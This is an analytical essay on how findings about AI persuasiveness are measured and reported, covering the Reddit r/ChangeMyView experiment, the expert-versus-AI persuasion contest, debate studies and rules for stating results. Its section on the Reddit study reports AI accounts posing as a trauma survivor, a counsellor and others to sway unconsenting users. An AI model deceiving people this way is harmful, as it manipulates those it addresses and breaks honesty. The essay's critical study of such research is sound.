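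| Condition | Models that wrote the replies | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | The same three, with details inferred from the poster's history | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community style | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |

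"All users" means people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before, and "experts" means those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that. Human replies earned a delta 2.7% of the time.

Linch compares the Reddit experiment with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated the persuasiveness of arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView. By his account, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments in OpenAI's test and at the 98th in the Reddit experiment, more than a standard deviation higher. He takes the gap as a sign that OpenAI's test missed much of what the model could do.

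The 98th percentile in the draft comes from two conditions that mixed three companies' models, so it isn't GPT-4o's score. The only condition that used GPT-4o alone used a version with extra training, which reached the 89th percentile of all users. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, that is less than half a standard deviation above OpenAI's 78th percentile.

Even that smaller gap compares two different measures. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments about other people's opinions, while the Reddit posters decided whether their own opinions had changed. Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying on such ratings, because how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how much it persuades. The Reddit percentiles also rank each condition's success rate against those of individual users. Most users rarely earn a delta, so a 9% success rate ranks near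 the top. In addition, the Reddit system posted only the best of 16 candidate replies, which would raise almost any model's score.

OpenAI has also measured opinion change directly. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test that compared articles and chatbots from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on political topics. The AI's text was no more persuasive overall, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Depending on the measure, GPT-4o was level with professionals, better than most amateurs, or close to the top tenth of a Reddit forum, and a result on one measure can't be converted into a result on another.

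The comparison with humans on Reddit has its own weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but human users chose which posts to answer. More than half of the posts were deleted by the people who wrote them and dropped from the analysis, which would inflate the AI's success rates if unconvinced people delete more often. Deletions probably can't explain the whole result. If every deleted post counted as a failure, and deletions were equally common in each condition, the AI's success rates would still be about 4% to 8%.

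The result is the best evidence so far that AI can change the minds of people who weren't paid to listen. It doesn't rebut the argument about attention, though, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView is asking strangers to argue with them.

The experiment also doesn't show how much lying helped the AI persuade people, because every condition allowed false identities. The AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, and Linch considers the ease with which it lied more important than the percentile. The first Yale experiment did include a comparison. Claude introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, and the difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on the five-point scale. Falsely claiming to have experienced trauma may well be more persuasive than falsely claiming to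 have a particular job, but nobody has shown this.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they filed a complaint with the university. The experiment broke the forum's rules against bots and undisclosed AI. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The posters had not consented to take part or to have a model infer their age, ethnicity and politics from their old comments.

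The researchers replied that the study was low-risk, that one of them had checked every comment before it was posted, and that malicious actors could already do the same at scale. A university ethics committee had advised them to follow the platform's rules in full, but its advice wasn't binding. They have since decided not to publish, so the percentiles that commentators quote come from a short draft that describes the experiment as still under way.

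## How to state a finding, with a worked case

Most people learn about an experiment from its title, its abstract or a headline, so a careless phrase there misleads far more readers than one in an appendix. A useful case is the paper that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and renamed in November to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

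### The contest with expert humans

The paper reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Three of them measured opinions on UK policy. The AI had the information prompt throughout, and its opponents came from five groups. The table gives each group's effect compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's advantage over that group with its 95% interval.

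| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's advantage (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; a bonus for each conversation; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; the same prizes and bonus; about 8 hours' paid research; choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
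| Coached debaters | 43 of the 56 | As above, with about 8 hours' coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; the same prizes; the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who competed over three weeks. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

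Debaters were coached using the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its prompt, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0pp (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The paper says coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. But the 6.0 comes from a different statistical model from the 4.6 in the table, so the lead may have narrowed by much less. The difference fell to 0.0pp (−1.7 to 1.6) only when the researchers also held the AI to human speed and message length.

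The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament winners. They were probably at a disadvantage, because typing arguments about pensions and museum exhibits is different from raising money in person. They also had no paid research time, no practice and no bonus for each conversation.

In the fourth experiment, which was closer to their usual work, eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK asked people to give some of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for from 2016 to 2023. They were compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve. In the June version, compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1).

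### What the new title adds

The June title does not indicate how the AI and the humans were competing. It soon spread, and Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) appeared in July.

"Text-based dialogue" is a useful limit to add, because the AI's speed helps it most in text. The debaters typed about 54 words in 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150 words a minute. The AI's average reply of 294 words appeared almost at once on the screen, but would take about two minutes to say aloud. The tie at human speed suggests that a spoken contest could be much closer, although nobody has run one. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, and mention rapport as another reason people might do better in speech. They also cite studies that found only a small advantage for political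 video over text, and no gain from adding skilled listening to video conversations.

The new title still leaves out several limits:

- The models. "AI" could mean any system, but the researchers tested six commercial models.
- The single session. Each listener had one conversation on an issue, and most of the effect had gone when the researchers re-contacted people months later.
- The stakes. Nobody could give more than £1, and changing an answer on a survey costs nothing.
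- The listeners. They were adults on Prolific who had agreed to take part for about £12 an hour.

An abstract has room for all of this, even though a title doesn't. The June abstract gives the numbers of people and conversations and describes the human experts in detail, but it doesn't name any models or mention that the listeners were paid.

The researchers also didn't tell listeners whether they were talking with a person or an AI, a condition that is easy to miss. This might have made the AI less persuasive, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they believe their partner is an AI. Or it might have made the AI more persuasive, if people would have distrusted a chatbot whose purpose they knew.

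### Debates that ended level

In another contest between AI and human debaters, the two sides won about equally often. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters in *This House Debates AI*. Five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

The 51.2% is presumably a share of the raters' 500 separate judgements, of which the model would have won 256, because a share of 100 debates would be a whole percentage. If the five raters of a debate usually agreed, the 500 judgements give little more information than 100 independent ones, and the margin of error is close to 10 percentage points. The true win rate could then be anywhere from about 41% to 61%.

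The findings "AI ties with human debaters" and "AI beats human debaters" come from different tests, so they need not conflict. The tie involved Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that was already old when Belluzzo and colleagues presented the results in May 2026. The raters in that study judged a debate between others, whereas in the later experiments the AI was trying to change the listeners' own minds. Llama scored higher than humans on clarity and confidence but about the same on evidence and how convincing it was. A polished speaker can win a debate without changing many minds, so even the same model might do better on one test than on the other.

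The model alone could account for much of the gap. In the 19-model study, Llama 3.1 405B moved opinion by about 8 points, close to what the elite debaters managed in their own experiment. The participants and issues differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with Llama and the debaters being equally persuasive.

### Positive and null results

A model's capability is the most it could do under any set-up, so each experiment gives only a minimum:

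**capability ≥ effect of any configuration tested**

If one configuration reliably moves opinion by 10 points and another has no effect, we still know that AI can move opinion by at least 10 points. But if the configuration with no effect is the only one anyone has tried, that minimum is zero, and we have learned almost nothing about how persuasive AI can be.

Testing a model in only one weak set-up can greatly underestimate its ability to persuade. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a tournament between 20 language-model debaters, including several versions of the same models with different amounts of computation. GPT-4-Turbo came first when it produced 16 candidate replies and used the best, but tenth when it produced only one. Claude 2.1 with extra computation finished above the single-reply GPT-4-Turbo. Anyone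 who tested only single replies would have thought GPT-4-Turbo was a middling debater. The judges were also language models, so the ranking may not hold for people.

The more likely an experiment was to find an ability if it existed, the more a null result should change our minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can move opinion by 5 points. The experiment is large enough to detect that effect 95% of the time if the prompt brings it out, and has a 5% false positive rate.

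| Chance that the prompt brings out the ability | Probability of the ability after a null result |
|---|---|
| 40% | 38% |
| 90% | 13% |

A null result from the careless prompt is barely informative, and recruiting ten times as many people would leave the 38% almost unchanged. A null result from better prompts would be informative.

A null result is informative when the researchers have tried several strong prompts and models, checked for refusals, and found an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. It helps if the same experiment detected another effect, which shows that the outcome measure worked. A null result is also informative when the question is about one particular configuration. For example, a company that wants to know whether its chatbot, as sold, changes customers' political views doesn't need to know what a better prompt could do.

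The tie with the coached debaters meets several of these conditions. Its interval excludes a gap of more than 1.7 points either way, and the same experiment clearly detected the 4.2-point drop when the researchers limited the AI. So the limited AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. But an AI might still win with short messages if its prompt were written for them. The information prompt asks for plenty of facts, which suits a 294-word reply better than a 51-word one.

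The same asymmetry applies to the humans. "Experts can't beat AI" is a null result about human ability, and the prizes, research time and coaching were meant to get the humans' best performance. They make the claim much more convincing for debaters than for canvassers, who got far less help. But eight hours of coaching isn't much for people who average nearly nine years of competitive experience, and the interval for its effect doesn't rule out a gain of 2.5 points.

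Hackenburg and colleagues also report that none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If single conversations vary by about 14 points, as in the 19-model study, one person's average has a standard error of over 3 points. The analysis pulls such noisy averages towards the group's average. People within a group seemed to differ by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, and if so, each person's own record gets roughly 4% of the weight. Someone who truly beat the AI would therefore have had an estimate close to the group's average. The small differences within groups do suggest that such people are rare, but the experiment can't rule out a few.

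### Rules for reporting a result

1. Name the model version and the dates of the test. Developers replace models within months, and sometimes update one without changing its name. The June paper lists its six models together but leaves to an appendix which of them took part in which experiment. Readers need that breakdown to know which models beat the debaters.

2. Report the prompt, any persuasion training, the tools and the effort that went into getting the best performance. Otherwise readers can't tell a weak model from a weak attempt. In a contest, the same goes for the humans. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) collected messages from professional political consultants because the crowdsourced messages in earlier studies can be of poor quality. Beating a bored crowd worker is a much smaller achievement than beating a consultant.

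3. Say whether the result is an average, a best case or a lower bound. The opinion results in the contest with experts average over several models. The donation result comes only from Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had consistently done best before. Both appear in the abstract as results for "AI".

4. Give the variation between models and prompts, ideally with a prediction interval for a new one. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) tested a debating system that can run on different language models. It matched or beat human debaters, but especially when it ran on advanced models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single score for the system would have hidden this. The opinion experiments in the later contest used only one persuasion prompt, so they give no idea of how much the lead depends on it.

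5. State direction and size separately, because direction usually generalises further. The AI's advantage over humans was positive on all ten policy issues but ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was also 8.7 points among listeners who began fairly opposed to the stance, compared with 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable.

6. Name the listeners, the topics and the outcome. In the 2024 debating experiment, an automated judge gave humans low marks for their sources. The humans had spoken their arguments aloud, and speakers rarely cite references. Human judges used different criteria, so whether the AI "beat" people depended partly on who was scoring.

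7. Keep capability apart from real-world influence. An experiment that pays people to listen can show that an AI is able to persuade, but not how many people it is persuading. Simon draws a further distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. A change in average opinion could come from either, so a paper shouldn't use the words interchangeably.

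For the opinion experiments in the contest, these rules lead to something like this:

> Commercial AI models instructed to argue from facts changed opinions more than expert humans did in typed conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. On average, they beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The listeners were paid online participants, the topics were ten UK policy questions, and the tests ran from October 2025 to May 2026. When the AI had to match human speed and message length, it tied with coached debaters. Most of its effect had faded after 5 to 10 months.

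That is short enough for an abstract. A title could be "Commercial AI models out-persuade experts in short typed chats with paid listeners", which is five words longer than the November title.

### Constraints on generality

Rules like these describe what the researchers did, but readers also need to know how far the researchers expect the result to extend, and why. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose that every empirical paper in psychology include such a statement in its discussion section. They note that few papers identify the population their findings apply to, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one possible.

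The statement covers participants, materials, procedures and the historical moment. For each, the researchers say which features they think matter to the result and which don't, and give a reason from evidence or theory. They leave out conditions obvious to almost any reader. They can end by saying they have no reason to expect the result to depend on anything else, which makes clear that they haven't tested everything.

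One benefit of stating a finding's scope is that readers know in advance which later studies count as repeating the original. If researchers claim that a result holds for all adults, a failure to reproduce it with pensioners counts against their claim, but if they claim it only for students, the same failure shows where the effect stops.

This matters even more for AI, because an exact repeat may be impossible once a company withdraws its model. Researchers therefore have to say which later models should give the same result. Existing advice doesn't cover this. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* ask researchers to describe the population clearly and to discuss how participants' nationality, social status and culture might affect the result. Researchers studying AI persuasion also need to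 discuss how the model's characteristics might affect the result.

For the contest with experts, a statement could read:

> We expect frontier models with the same prompt to out-persuade trained debaters in typed chats on other policy issues, because the AI's lead appeared on all ten issues and against every group of humans. We expect the size of the lead to vary, since it varied threefold between issues. We have no evidence about speech, about listeners who know the AI is trying to persuade them, or about decisions with serious consequences.

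Anyone could test the first sentence with whatever models are current next year.

### Are careful findings any use for policy?

One objection is that stating findings this carefully makes research useless to the people who need it. An official who has to decide this year whether to regulate political chatbots can't do much with a finding about six models, one prompt and ten issues, especially when newer models will have replaced those six before any law takes effect.

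The objection is partly right, because a long list of limits that doesn't show which ones matter teaches readers to skip it. A sensible test is whether leaving out a condition could change somebody's decision. For example, a British official needs to know that the listeners were being paid to stay in the conversation, but has little need to know that they all spoke fluent English.

A researcher can word a finding carefully and still make a broad judgement, by reporting what the experiment found and then adding, "We think current frontier models would probably out-persuade most professionals in a typed chat." The official gets a usable answer and can see which part the researchers measured and which part they inferred. Caution doesn't always require a broad finding. If one available configuration can do serious harm, that may be enough to justify safeguards against it.

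The conditions can also be the most useful part of a finding. A regulator told only that "AI out-persuades experts" has few options to consider besides a ban. But the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed, which suggests a specific measure to test, such as limiting how much a campaign's chatbot can send at once. The evidence isn't strong enough to write that limit into law.

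Broad claims also do harm when they turn out to be wrong. An official who read in 2025 that AI was no more persuasive than a campaign advert might have dropped the subject, although newer models seem to have become more persuasive than the advert within about a year. If the claim had included the model's name and a date, the official would have had a reason to check again.

### Three claims, rewritten

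"Model size does not matter." The 19-model study could easily leave this impression, because its abstract says that increasing model scale had smaller effects than training and prompting did. But a smaller effect is still an effect, and the estimate for commercial models was too imprecise to show whether size mattered. A better version would be:

> Among ten open models with the same post-training, each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.8 points of persuasion. For commercial models, the evidence is consistent with either no gain or a similar gain.

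"Personalisation does not work." Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, describes the personalisation effect in the 19-model study more accurately as "small, although non-zero". *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues, seems to point the other way. In short debates with 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. But that figure compares a personalised AI with a person, so it doesn't isolate what the personal data added. The claim could become:

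> Giving a model a few personal details before a conversation added about 0.4 points on average, when the model could already respond to what people told it. Richer data or other methods might add more.

The claim that "AI is three times as good as professionals at raising money" is based on the June abstract's "nearly 3x more effective", which is the ratio of 17.2 pence to the canvassers' 6.4. This ratio is much less reliable than the gap of 10.8 pence, because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain, with an interval from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. With the gap held at 10.8 pence, the AI would be less than twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect were 12.8 pence, and nearly 12 times as effective if it were 1 penny.

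Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because gifts of less than a pound may not say much about real donations. AppcoUK's own record supports him. Its canvassers raised £824,297 from 22,583 people for Save the Children, an average of £36.50 each. Someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus they have just received isn't making the same kind of decision. A safer version is:

> In typed chats, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give about 11 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.
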